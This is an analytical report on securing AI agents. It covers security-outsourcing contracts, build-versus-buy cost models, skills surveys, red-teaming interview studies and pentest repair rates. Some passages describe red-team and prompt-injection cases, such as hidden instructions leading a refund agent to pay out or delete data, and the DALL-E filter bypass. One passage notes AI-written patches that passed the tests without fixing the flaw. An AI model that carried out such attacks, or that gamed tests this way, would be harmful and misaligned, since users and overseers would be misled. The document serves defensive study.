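Splitting the loss saves some money but leaves a breach just as likely. The contract in the last row, which Hui and colleagues propose, does much better. The client gets a refund only if it meets the standard, and the provider has to try hard because it will owe the full amount. After a breach, the provider must be able to check whether the client met the standard, but not exactly how much effort it made. An attacker may have deleted some of the evidence, so Hui and colleagues suggest setting the standard slightly low. For the refund agent, the contract could require a working payment cap, restricted outgoing connections and a reply to urgent alerts within an hour. The shop's settings and logs would show whether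 it had complied.

Many real contracts include such conditions but pay very little. Hui and colleagues looked at the terms of eight providers. One of them, Dell SecureWorks, refunded one-thirtieth of the monthly charge for a managed firewall, and only if the client had met its obligations. On a charge of $30,000 a month, that would be $1,000, or 0.1% of a $1 million loss. Many providers also cap their liability at a year's fees. In the model, a provider with so little at stake would make almost no effort. Real providers presumably work harder because they want renewals and good references, which the model leaves out.

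Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, reached the same result for refunds and found that adding a penalty paid to an outsider does not help. They prove that the provider makes the right effort only when it bears the full loss, and that clients then stop making an effort. Their solution requires a provider with at least two clients. When one client suffers a breach, the provider pays the others, so it has a reason to work hard and the victim has no refund to rely on. This works in theory, but none of the contracts that Hui and colleagues examined used it, and a provider may be reluctant to pay companies that have lost nothing.

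A client may not know that a breach has happened. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, show that a provider responsible for both preventing and detecting breaches has little reason to look for its own failures. If the provider owes $100,000 for any breach that comes to light, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will discover an unreported one, staying silent costs it $30,000 on average, while reporting costs $100,000. G5 Cybersecurity's *Want Better Security?*, a short digest of research from 2010, describes a contract that penalises the provider for a breach but rewards it for reporting one. With a penalty of $200,000, a reward of $150,000 and the same 30% chance of discovery, reporting would cost the provider $50,000 and staying silent would cost $60,000 on average, so it would do better to report.

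Schneier recommends using one company to manage security devices and another to monitor them. Cezar and colleagues agree that this improves detection but find that it can make the overall result worse, partly because a single provider can use what it learns from one job in the other. Hiring employees does not remove the conflict of interest, because a developer who monitors their own agent also has little reason to look hard for their own mistakes.

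### Judging quality before buying

Buyers also have to choose a tester before seeing any work. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half of all testing firms do a thorough job, which is worth $60,000 to the buyer and costs $35,000 to carry out. The others run a scanner and tidy up the output, work that is worth $5,000 and costs $2,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $32,500. That doesn't cover the thorough firms' costs, so they leave the market and the buyer ends up with a scan, although the buyer and a thorough firm would both have gained from a proper test at $40,000.

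References and reputations can prevent this. Schneier thinks it is hard to tell good computer security from bad, and suggests asking around and choosing the industry leader. His advice is less helpful for AI agents, because few firms have tested them for long and a leader in network testing may know little about prompt injection.

An in-house security team's effectiveness is also hard to measure. A reader told Network Computing that he kept security in-house because he couldn't measure how effective providers were, and the magazine asked in reply how companies measure their own teams. A company can test either kind of team by hiding five realistic flaws in a test copy of its agent and counting how many the team reports. A team that finds only one has probably missed other things too, and even a team that finds all five may miss a new kind of attack. The company also needs someone who knows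 enough to plant convincing flaws.

### Why buyers need knowledge of their own

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the name *absorptive capacity* to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and cited research showing that companies with their own research departments make better use of outside information. They were writing about innovation, so applying the idea to security is a plausible extrapolation.

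Suppose a tester reports that a planted sentence made the agent delete a database table. The better fix, as in the Portland State labs, is to remove the agent's ability to delete tables. But a developer who doesn't understand prompt injection may block only that sentence, and the company will have paid for the report without becoming much safer.

An outside assessment might cost $50,000 and find ten flaws that would each cost the company $10,000 on average. Staff who can repair only three of them save $30,000, which is less than the assessment cost, while staff who can repair eight save $80,000. Training therefore partly complements outside testing, because it makes the testing more valuable. It is also partly a substitute, because a trained team can do some of the testing itself.

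### A break-even example

Suppose an internal testing team costs $600,000 a year plus $5,000 for each assessment. An outside firm charges $40,000 per assessment, and the company's staff spend another $10,000 worth of time explaining the system. For n assessments a year:

Internal cost = $600,000 + $5,000 × n

Outside cost = $50,000 × n

The two costs are equal when n = 600,000 / 45,000, or about 13.3. At 13 assessments the outside firm is cheaper by $15,000, and at 14 the internal team is cheaper by $30,000. A company with three agents that it tests twice a year should therefore buy, while one with twenty agents should consider hiring if it can find the people and they can handle the workload.

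If customers or regulators require six of the assessments to be done by independent outsiders, the company pays for those either way, and the internal team has to justify its cost on the rest. The threshold for building a team then rises by six assessments, to about 19.

The break-even number of assessments also depends on the share of findings that get fixed. Suppose every assessment finds ten flaws. Developers fix five when outside experts report them, but eight when an internal tester sits nearby and helps. An outside assessment then costs $10,000 per repaired flaw, and the internal team becomes cheaper per repair above 8 assessments a year. But internal testers may share the developers' assumptions and so miss flaws. If they find only five and developers fix four, the threshold is about 17. If the company trains its developers to fix eight flaws in ten, whoever reports them, the threshold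 returns to the original 13.

Cheaper AI testing can raise or lower the threshold. If an automated service cuts the outside price from $40,000 to $10,000 and staff still spend $10,000 worth of time explaining the system, each assessment costs $20,000 and the threshold rises to 40 a year. If the same tools let one specialist at $200,000 a year replace the internal team, the threshold falls back to about 13. Low prices may also lead the company to test after every major change. At 100 assessments a year, even the original team would cost $1.1 million, while the automated service would cost $2 million.

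### Vendors' comparisons and missing data

Companies that sell testing publish their own comparisons, which are best read as sales arguments. Synack's *The Hidden Costs of Building an AI Pentesting Solution* warns against building an AI testing tool in-house. It puts an engineer at about $185,000 a year and mentions monthly bills of $87,000 for running AI agents. Two engineers and a year of such bills would cost about $1.41 million. But Synack attributes the bills only to "some teams" and gives no price for its own product, so readers can't tell which option is cheaper.

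Most of the contracts that Hui and colleagues examined refund part of a fee but leave the client with nearly all of the loss. This suggests that buying transfers little risk to the provider, contrary to Synack's argument. Synack's point that a company may still have to pay for independent tests after building its own tool is more convincing, and that added cost raised the threshold to 19.

Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* (April 2026) recommends continuous automated testing, which the company sells, for systems that change often. It also acknowledges that findings will pile up unless someone in the customer's organisation sorts them and acts on them. This second point deserves more weight than the recommendation because it doesn't help sell the product. It also fits what Cohen and Levinthal would predict.

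In economic theory, frequent testing favours an internal team and compulsory outside tests favour buying, but a company needs data to estimate the sizes of these effects. It can get some figures from its own records, including the hours staff spend briefing testers and the share of findings they fix within three months. The number of flaws each group of testers misses is harder to measure, but the company can estimate it by having internal and outside testers examine the same agent separately. If the internal team finds 12 flaws, the outsiders find 10 and 6 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the groups have found 16, which leaves about 4 that both missed. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones.

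## What surveys say organisations do

About half of organisations plan to meet their cybersecurity needs mainly by training existing staff, and most of the rest are split almost evenly between hiring specialists and using consultants. These figures come from a February 2026 survey of 400 people by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The survey covered cybersecurity in general. Nobody seems to have published a large survey on how organisations secure their AI agents, and the general figures may not hold for them.

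### Training, hiring and consultants

The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) found that 57% of respondents saw a gap in their organisation's "AI security and risk management", the joint highest share among eight areas. This includes the 24% of all respondents who called the gap significant. The other 43% rated their organisation's ability as adequate or strong.

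The foundation also asked which approach respondents would prioritise in 2026 in each of twenty technical areas. Gerosa and Lawson (2026), in *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report*, give separate figures for the 157 respondents in Europe. The two areas closest to agent security are cybersecurity and AI:

| Area | Train existing staff | Hire | Use consultants | Not a priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
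| Cybersecurity, all respondents | 50% | 23% | 21% | 6% |
| Cybersecurity, Europe | 46% | 31% | 20% | 3% |
| AI and machine learning, all respondents | 46% | 19% | 25% | 10% |
| AI and machine learning, Europe | 56% | 16% | 15% | 13% |

In their main text, Gerosa and colleagues leave out people who said cybersecurity was not a priority, which raises the shares to 53% for training and 24% for hiring. The hiring share is less than half the training share, but it is the highest hiring share of any area they show. They suggest that some organisations may consider security too specialised to teach in-house.

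Training's lead in cybersecurity almost disappears once consultants are counted with new hires, since both come from outside the current staff. Hiring and using consultants together make up 44% of the cybersecurity answers, against 50% for training, a difference small enough to be chance. The consultant figures appear only in the appendix. Cybersecurity is the only one of the twenty areas in which more respondents would hire than use consultants. Cloud computing is a tie, and consultants are more popular in the other eighteen. The report's headline, that organisations are 3.5 times more likely to train than to hire, therefore omits the more popular alternative to training in most areas.

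When the foundation asked how organisations make sure their technical staff have the right skills, 22% of respondents said they hire consultants. The question covered all technical work and allowed several answers. For AI projects, 32% planned to partner with vendors, startups or academia. The European edition gives the full wording of that option as partnering "to co-develop solutions". Such partners help build AI products and may never check them for security flaws.

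In the survey reported by Gerosa and colleagues, 37% of respondents ticked "Upskilling takes time and can be ineffective at training for complex roles". Gerosa and colleagues take this to mean that 37% believe training can be ineffective in highly specialised roles, which would presumably include finding new attacks on agents. But someone who thought only that training takes time could have ticked it too. Fewer respondents, 23%, chose a narrower option, that training doesn't work for senior roles because nobody can teach such broad expertise.

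European respondents were somewhat more likely to see a gap in AI security (61%, against 55% elsewhere), but that difference could be chance. Excluding respondents who said cybersecurity was not a priority, 32% of Europeans would put hiring first, which implies that about 19% of everyone else would. This difference is probably not chance, and a shortage of staff may explain it, since 48% of Europeans called their cybersecurity teams understaffed, compared with 34% elsewhere. The European results can't confirm the global ones, because the same people's answers went into both.

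### What "7.9x" means

Gerosa and colleagues report that organisations favour training over hiring by "7.9x" for understanding the business and "7.7x" for keeping staff. These figures measure opinion, not how long employees stay. For each topic, respondents said whether training was better, hiring was better or the two were about the same. On these two topics, just over 60% chose training and 8% chose hiring. The ratios appear to be the first share divided by the second, since 62 divided by 8 is about 7.8. The report doesn't give a formula and its appendix has no table for this question, but all six published ratios fit this calculation, allowing for rounding.

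A ratio like this can change a lot if a few people answer differently. Only about 29 people (8%) preferred hiring. If ten of those who saw no difference had chosen hiring, the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to 5.8. The ratio also leaves out people who saw no difference, who gave about 30% of the answers on these two topics.

The claim that hiring takes 53% longer than training has a firmer basis, because respondents estimated actual times. They chose bands such as "4 to 6 months", and the researchers used the middle of each band to calculate averages. By these estimates, filling a post takes roughly five months, and the new employee then needs just under four to reach normal productivity. Training an existing employee for a new technical role takes about five and a half months. Hiring takes longer because of recruitment. Once they start, new employees become productive sooner than retrained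 ones, so the report's summary is wrong to say that new hires "take 53% longer to reach productivity". None of the ratios account for deadlines, but a company that plans to launch an agent in three months may not have time to hire or train, which is a practical reason to pay a consultant.

### Training that does not happen

More organisations have AI policies than provide comprehensive training in AI security. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a press release about a survey of 947 people, reports that 54% of organisations have AI governance policies and 38% provide comprehensive AI security training. The full results are in SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026). The 54% is made up of 21% with a comprehensive framework and 33% with a basic policy. The 38% is made up of 20% that trained all staff and 18% that trained only the cybersecurity team.

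The 20% figure is more useful for agent security because training only the security team doesn't reach developers. Even a course for all staff may cover little more than which chatbots employees can use and what they shouldn't paste into them.

Respondents' main barriers to training were lack of time, chosen by 60%, and budget, chosen by 54%. The full report explains that they could choose up to three barriers, although the press release says 60% named workload as their "single greatest training barrier". When SANS asked for the one biggest obstacle to closing skills gaps, budget came first with 36% and lack of time second with 21%. Free courses solve the budget problem, but staff still need time to take them.

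SANS also found that 60% of respondents considered skills a bigger problem than headcount, up from 52% in 2025. It concludes that employers should invest in the people they already have. The answers don't establish that training is the better remedy, because respondents had to choose between "Unable to hire enough people" and "Current team has a gap in skills". A team that can't test an agent for prompt injection has a skills gap, which its employer could close by hiring a tester, training a developer or paying a consultant.

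In the same survey, 55% of respondents said it takes six months or more to fill a senior security role, defined as one requiring 10 to 15 years' experience. Some organisations are nevertheless building specialist teams. SANS reports that 32% had created or filled a post for an AI security engineer and 23% one for an AI red team specialist. It describes these as shares of the organisations that were adding roles, but 28% of the people who answered said they had added none, so it is unclear which group the percentages refer to. They don't show what share of all companies has an AI red team.

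### How security teams fill gaps

The largest of these surveys is ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). In July and August 2025, ISC2, the association behind the CISSP certificate, surveyed 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity. AI was the skill their teams most often needed (41%), ahead of cloud security (36%).

ISC2, unusually, asked people what they meant by AI skills. The most common answer was using AI to detect and respond to threats (42%). Fewer people chose defending AI models from attack (35%) or securing the connections between AI and cloud or edge systems (31%). A shortage of "AI skills" in a security team may therefore have nothing to do with securing agents. Hiring managers also seem less concerned about AI than their staff are. While 44% of professionals thought AI skills were in demand, 27% of hiring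 managers were prioritising them.

To deal with skills shortages of all kinds, 28% of respondents said their organisation gives staff time for professional development during working hours, 24% said it budgets for internal training, and 22% said it trains employees from outside the security team. For outside help, 20% reported outsourcing work, 19% using service providers, and 17% hiring temporary contractors. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the share using any of these three kinds of outside help could be from 20% to 56%.

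These training figures are much lower than the Linux Foundation's, where 57% said their organisation trains existing technical staff to fill gaps. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because ISC2 split training into several options, and each attracts fewer people than a single broad option. The respondents also differed. The foundation surveyed people who arrange training, while many of ISC2's respondents would receive it. A quarter of ISC2's respondents said that skills shortages left them without the time or resources to train security staff.

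In a July survey of people working in security, ISC2 (2026) found that 62% did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational cybersecurity skills, while 26% thought it had. That fits the IBM penetration tests, in which many of the flaws were ordinary.

### Job adverts

Job adverts are a useful check on surveys because they record what employers ask for when they are hiring. According to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), 28.5% of cybersecurity job adverts in the G7 countries required AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The figures come from the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) describes the research as led by Cisco, which sells network and security products.

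An employer can add "AI skills" to an advert at no cost, and the phrase covers both an analyst who uses a chatbot to summarise alerts and an engineer who can isolate an agent's code. If employers mean what ISC2's respondents meant, many of these adverts are for people who will use AI in security work. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports that the consortium also found technical security jobs becoming more strategic, but this finding isn't specific to agents either.

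In a Cisco survey reported by SC Media, 49% of employers said they struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents, and 48% said the same of technical depth in cybersecurity. Securing an agent takes both. But experience of agents could mean having used one to write code, so even the 49% figure probably overstates the demand for people who can secure agents.

Senior roles grew by 65% over the year and junior roles by 5.9%. Organisations that want experienced specialists therefore face growing competition, while those willing to train beginners may find it easier to recruit. Similarly, only 4% of SANS's respondents said entry-level posts were the hardest to fill.

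Employers appear to want proof of ability more than certificates. SANS announced that certificates had become the leading way to validate skills, with 64% of organisations using them. But when it asked what mattered most in hiring, 55% chose technical capability, 46% work experience and only 21% certification. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 93% considered hands-on experience important and 76% considered certificates important, but only 31% called certificates very or extremely important. In the SANS survey, 49% of organisations test candidates' skills when hiring. Testing seems better than relying on certificates for agent security, where certificates are new and courses go out of date quickly.

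### Who answered, and who asked

The results depend heavily on whom each organisation surveyed, and most of the publishers earn money from training or certificates.

| Source | Who answered | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|
| Gerosa and colleagues | People who hire, recruit or train IT staff, 52% of them at companies that mainly sell IT | Courses and certificates |
| Gerosa and Lawson | The 157 Europeans in the same survey, 58% of them at such companies | Courses and certificates |
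| SANS | Security leaders (72%), HR staff (16%) and people with both jobs (12%), mostly in North America | Courses, and certificates through GIAC |
| ISC2 | People responsible for cybersecurity at their workplace | Certificates and courses |
| SC Media, on the AI Workforce Consortium | Nobody, for the main figure, which comes from job adverts | Security products and training, through Cisco |

The Linux Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. The head of its training business wrote the report's foreword, and KodeKloud, a training company, sponsored it and helped distribute the survey. People who heard about the survey from a training company probably value training more than most managers do, which may be one reason 94% rated upskilling as important. The foundation also paid a panel company to find respondents, which should have reduced the bias, but it doesn't report how many respondents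 came from each source.

*ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* (Dubie, 2026) reported in July that ISC2 was developing a certificate in AI security, so ISC2 too will benefit if employers believe they lack those skills. The publishers' interests are easier to see in what they emphasise than in the respondents' answers, which are not necessarily false. For example, one ratio compares training with hiring and leaves out consultants. The foundation deserves credit for publishing the appendix and underlying data that make choices like this visible.

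There are also reasons to doubt some of the answers. Of the 1,077 people who started the foundation's survey, 530 finished it and 400 passed the quality checks. Even after those checks, 28% of respondents said that more than two-fifths of their new technical employees leave within six months. It is hard to believe that more than a quarter of companies lose staff that fast, so some people may have guessed or misread the question. The stated margin of error of 4.9 percentage points doesn't cover mistakes like these, and it assumes a random sample, which this was not.

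Comparisons between years need similar care. Gerosa and colleagues stress that the share of respondents citing security and privacy as a barrier to new technology rose from 17% in 2024 to 48% in 2026. But only 77 people answered the question in 2024, and the figure was already 45% in 2025, so there is little sign of a recent surge. The share who call their cybersecurity teams understaffed fell from 54% of 556 respondents in 2025 to 40% in 2026. This change is more reliable. It is too large to be chance, although a different mix of respondents could explain some of it. On this measure the shortage of security staff has eased, though they may still be scarce.

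The biggest problem with using these surveys to learn about agents is that respondents can interpret "AI security" differently. The IT manager of the online shop could rate its AI security as adequate because employees know not to paste customer records into a chatbot, even though its refund agent has no spending limit. Another manager, who has just read about prompt injection, could report a significant gap at a company with much better protection. People are more likely to report a problem when they are aware of it, so a rise in reported gaps could be a good sign if it reflects growing awareness.

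### Questions that surveys have not asked

None of these surveys asked who tests an organisation's AI agents. The closest figures cover consultants and outsourcing in general, and they probably miss much outside testing, because a company that buys a penetration test every year at its customers' insistence may not count this as filling a skills gap. The answers also combine tasks that economic theory treats separately. A company that designs permissions itself, buys its testing and shares monitoring with a provider would have to choose a single priority in the Linux Foundation's survey, so the results can't show whether organisations divide the work as the theory predicts.

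A survey would be more useful if respondents answered questions about one agent that their organisation already runs, such as who chose its permissions, who last tried to attack it, who monitors it at night and how many of its reported flaws developers have fixed. Respondents could look up the answers, which would distinguish companies that use outside experts for one task from those that rely on them for everything.

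Surveys of what developers know about prompt injection are just as hard to find. Asking developers to rate their own knowledge would not help much, since those in the Gemini experiment were overconfident. Researchers could instead describe an agent that reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds, and ask what a hostile customer could make it do. They could also offer several repairs, such as a stricter prompt, a filter for suspicious phrases and a refund limit enforced outside the model, and ask which would still work if the model obeyed the attacker. A developer who chooses the stricter prompt needs training, whatever their manager has said about the company's skills.

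## Interviews and case reports on internal and outside security teams

Interviews and case reports sometimes show what happens when a tester finds a flaw that would delay a launch. Surveys can't show this, though they can count the companies that hire consultants. Most of the interviews and case reports cover AI systems in general and deal with harmful output as well as break-ins. For both kinds of problem, the tester needs someone with authority to act on the findings.

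### Whose findings led to changes

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eight worked inside technology companies, two for firms that tested other companies' systems, two on government projects and five at universities. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

One of the outsourced testers had worked on weather-forecasting software. His team got into the backend, paused sensors linked to the AI system, and generated fake disaster reports. Managers at first liked the reports and considered using them for promotion on social media, but then ordered the attacks to stop. According to the tester, they were furious and wanted the "blue team", the defenders, to win. The flaw was in the system's architecture. The defenders had no way to repair it, and the testers, despite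 having plenty of access, had no authority to get the design changed.

The other outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team should win because it would save trouble later. Ren and colleagues don't establish the boss's motive, but a testing firm that wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. Contract theory predicts that a provider may work less hard than it promised, and here the pressure to do so came from the tester's boss. The tester also described a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

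Internal testers met resistance too. One engineer tested an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of the standards for Apple's App Store, and colleagues joked that the product director and the testers were always on opposing sides. But her team worked on the app every day and could tell developers where and how to fix a fault. Apple's standards probably helped as well, since her company couldn't get the app into the store just by overruling its testers.

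People who work inside a company can still take a narrow view of its risks. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of banned keywords and checked whether an automatic commenting system used them. They discussed only the keywords. A university researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers have already put defences.

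Outside experts may bring fresh ideas, but a client can restrict them as tightly as an internal team. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. A manager told the testers to be imaginative and to skip attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed those, but only testing could confirm that.

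Late testing made these conflicts worse. Eleven participants said that red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding means expensive changes and a missed deadline. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development. For the online shop's refund agent, a tester could review the list of tools and permissions before anyone connects the agent to the payment system, when removing a tool takes almost no work.

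The study is small, and the researchers heard only the testers' side. The managers may have had good reasons to stop a test, such as a risk to a live service. Still, the interviews include a serious finding that nobody acted on, and companies seldom publish such cases.

### What companies publish about their own testing

A second interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), contains little about how organisations work. The researchers interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and projects about security exploits were excluded. The recruitment figures are more useful here. Only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to talk, compared with 19 of the 60 other people invited. That difference could be chance, but the researchers also note that companies often do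 this work in confidential settings. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what companies decide to publish.

OpenAI considers timing, subject expertise and the sensitivity of intellectual property when deciding who tests its models, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Internal teams usually set the first priorities because they have already seen the test results and know what developers expect the model to do. Their early observations then help direct outside testing. Internal testers can also do work that the company can't legally or safely show to outsiders.

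Outsiders supply knowledge that the company lacks. For example, scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. In an earlier campaign, testers found that indirect visual descriptions could get sexually explicit images past the defences of DALL-E, an image generator. Unlike the flaw in the weather software, they found this one early enough for the company to act on it, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

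Ahmad and colleagues also value outsiders for their independence, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. That independence is limited because OpenAI chooses the testers, the version they see and the instructions they receive. Even an honest campaign can therefore miss a subject that nobody at the company thought to include. Open-ended instructions, which OpenAI uses when looking for new risks, reduce this problem.

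*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the work of a permanent internal team across Microsoft. The company said the team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products tested were applications and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's term for AI assistants. About three-quarters of the team's targets were therefore products built around a model, where decisions about tools and permissions matter most.

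A team that stays in place can also check its own predictions. In June, after twelve months of red-team operations, Microsoft (2026) revised its list of the ways agents fail. The results confirmed some of the original predictions, disproved others and revealed failures that nobody had expected. Microsoft added seven types of failure, including attacks through plugins and tool servers, and concluded that agents which operate a screen need their own category. A consultancy with many clients could learn the same way, though confidentiality would limit what it could tell each of them. A company with three agents has too few cases to learn much from its own tests.

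The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI uses outside experts to fill gaps in its knowledge and Microsoft uses an internal team to accumulate knowledge across products. But both companies have far more money and staff than most, and both chose what to publish. Firms can gain customers by describing flaws they fixed but have little to gain from describing flaws they knowingly shipped, so such failures are almost certainly under-reported.

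In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined recent cases and the research literature. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A customer would learn more from the share of serious findings that developers fixed before release than from the number of red-team operations a company has run.

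### An outside engagement from scope to report

Suppose the online shop hires a firm to test its refund agent. They first agree on the scope, meaning what the testers may attack and what they are trying to find out. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with a question about who could harm whom, and how. The shop might ask whether a customer could get a refund they aren't owed or read another customer's order.

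The security consultancy NVISO warns in *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) that a test validates only what the client has defined as its target. If the shop's contract covers only the chat window, for example, the testers won't try hiding an instruction in an e-mail attachment. The contract should also name the person who can halt a test and require that person to record the reason, which would make it harder to stop a test merely because it was succeeding.

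Next, the shop decides what access to give the outside testers. Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off. Testing an early version leaves time for changes, but safeguards added later may make the findings obsolete. The released product has all its real protections, but by then users are exposed to any flaw. A few weeks before launch, the shop could give the testers a complete copy of the agent with its final settings, connected to a test payment account. It should normally provide the source code too. Having the source code saved IBM's testers time, and a client that withholds it may pay outsiders to rediscover what its developers already know.

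Outside testers will probably use AI during the test. *Beyond Automation* (2026) reports that 159 of 167 survey respondents had used tools based on language models for penetration testing in the previous twelve months. Of those users, 54.1% relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code and 21.4% on agents designed for penetration testing. But the practitioners did not generally think the tools could complete the work on their own. More than a third of the respondents didn't work in security roles, so the results may not describe professional firms exactly.

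The shop is therefore paying partly for human judgement and should ask where it comes in, for example whether a person chooses the attacks or only checks what an AI tool has found. It should also ask where the tool sends the shop's code and customer data. Ren and colleagues found much less enthusiasm for automation. Of the 15 red teamers they asked, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but avoided the existing ones, which participants called inaccurate or poorly matched to their needs. Those interviews took place earlier and concerned harmful content, which may be harder for software to judge than a successful break-in.

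The testers then write a report. OpenAI usually asks its outside testers to record the exact prompt and response, the type of problem, the level of risk and the reasons for that rating. A report on an agent should also include the tool calls that followed and how many attempts succeeded. A finding such as "In 12 of 50 attempts, this e-mail caused a $500 refund without an order number" is more useful to a developer than "The agent can be manipulated" because it shows what to reproduce and which check is missing.

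### Repair, retest and what the client learns

Many of the problems that outside testers report go unfixed. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 penetration tests that the security company Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. In tests of AI applications, 32% of findings were high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved only 38% of those high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of test.

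The report also states that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 38%. The 86% describes an organisation in the middle of the range, while the 38% appears to pool findings from many organisations, so a few customers with many unrepaired flaws could pull it down. The previous year's figures offer a fairer comparison. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) reports that organisations had resolved 21% of serious AI findings, 69% of serious findings overall and more than 75% of those in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

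AI repairs lag for several possible reasons. No patch completely removes prompt injection, so a developer may have to redesign the agent or give up a feature. Some flaws are in a model that another company controls. AI tests are also newer than most other tests, so customers have had less time to act on the results, which may partly explain the rise from 21% to 38%. Some developers may not know how to make the repair, and this is the only one of these causes that training could remove.

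Executives may not notice how long repairs take. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports a median of 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, although many organisations aim for seven. In the accompanying survey, 57% of top executives thought their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of security practitioners agreed. Cobalt also found that organisations with continuous testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that tested mainly for compliance or as the need arose. Cobalt sells testing, so it has an interest in this result. Organisations with continuous programmes probably also have better-staffed security teams, so the testing may explain only part of the difference.

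An AI assistant can speed up repairs, but its work needs checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex vulnerabilities under varying conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known attack route and introduced no errors into the application's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause, and others closed only some of the routes. The researchers chose difficult cases, and newer models may do better. They conclude that the work needs skilled engineers who know the code, and an outside firm can rarely supply those.

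For the same reason, after a repair, testers should try new wording and other routes as well as the original attack, then check that the payment limit still holds.

Retests also need enough attempts. If an attack originally worked 20% of the time and the repair did nothing, ten attempts in a row would have about an 11% chance of all failing (0.8¹⁰). With twenty attempts, that chance falls to about 1%. If a contract pays for only a single retest of each finding, testers could easily certify a repair that doesn't work.

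Finally, the client needs to keep some of what the testers learned. OpenAI turns findings from outside testing campaigns into automated evaluations it can run on later models. The shop could ask for the attack scripts along with the written report, then have its own developer turn each script into a permanent test and watch the retest. If it receives only the report, it may pay another firm to find the same kind of flaw next year. The contract should state who owns the scripts, because a testing firm may prefer to keep them for other clients.

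### When reports arrive faster than repairs

In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, the company and its partners use its models to search for vulnerabilities in important software. These outsiders find flaws much faster than anyone can deal with them. The targets are mostly ordinary programs, not agents, but the people who receive the reports have the same work of checking and repairing flaws.

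In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reported that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source projects. By his count, about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix. The article also describes the 4,866 as "almost 13%", but that is their share of all 37,966 findings, most of which had not reached a maintainer.

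The 4% is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's own dashboard and found a second, higher count. The ledger's "fixed" label covered 217 flaws, while the dashboard counted 629 for which maintainers had released a fix, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. The two counts also give very different pictures of recent progress:

| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
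|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Ledger entries marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Flaws with a released fix, from the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, but the dashboard gained 208. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen points out, ends its post by promoting its own products. Even by the dashboard's higher count, though, maintainers had released fixes for only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Many of those reports were probably recent, since more than half of the ledger's entries appeared after the September update.

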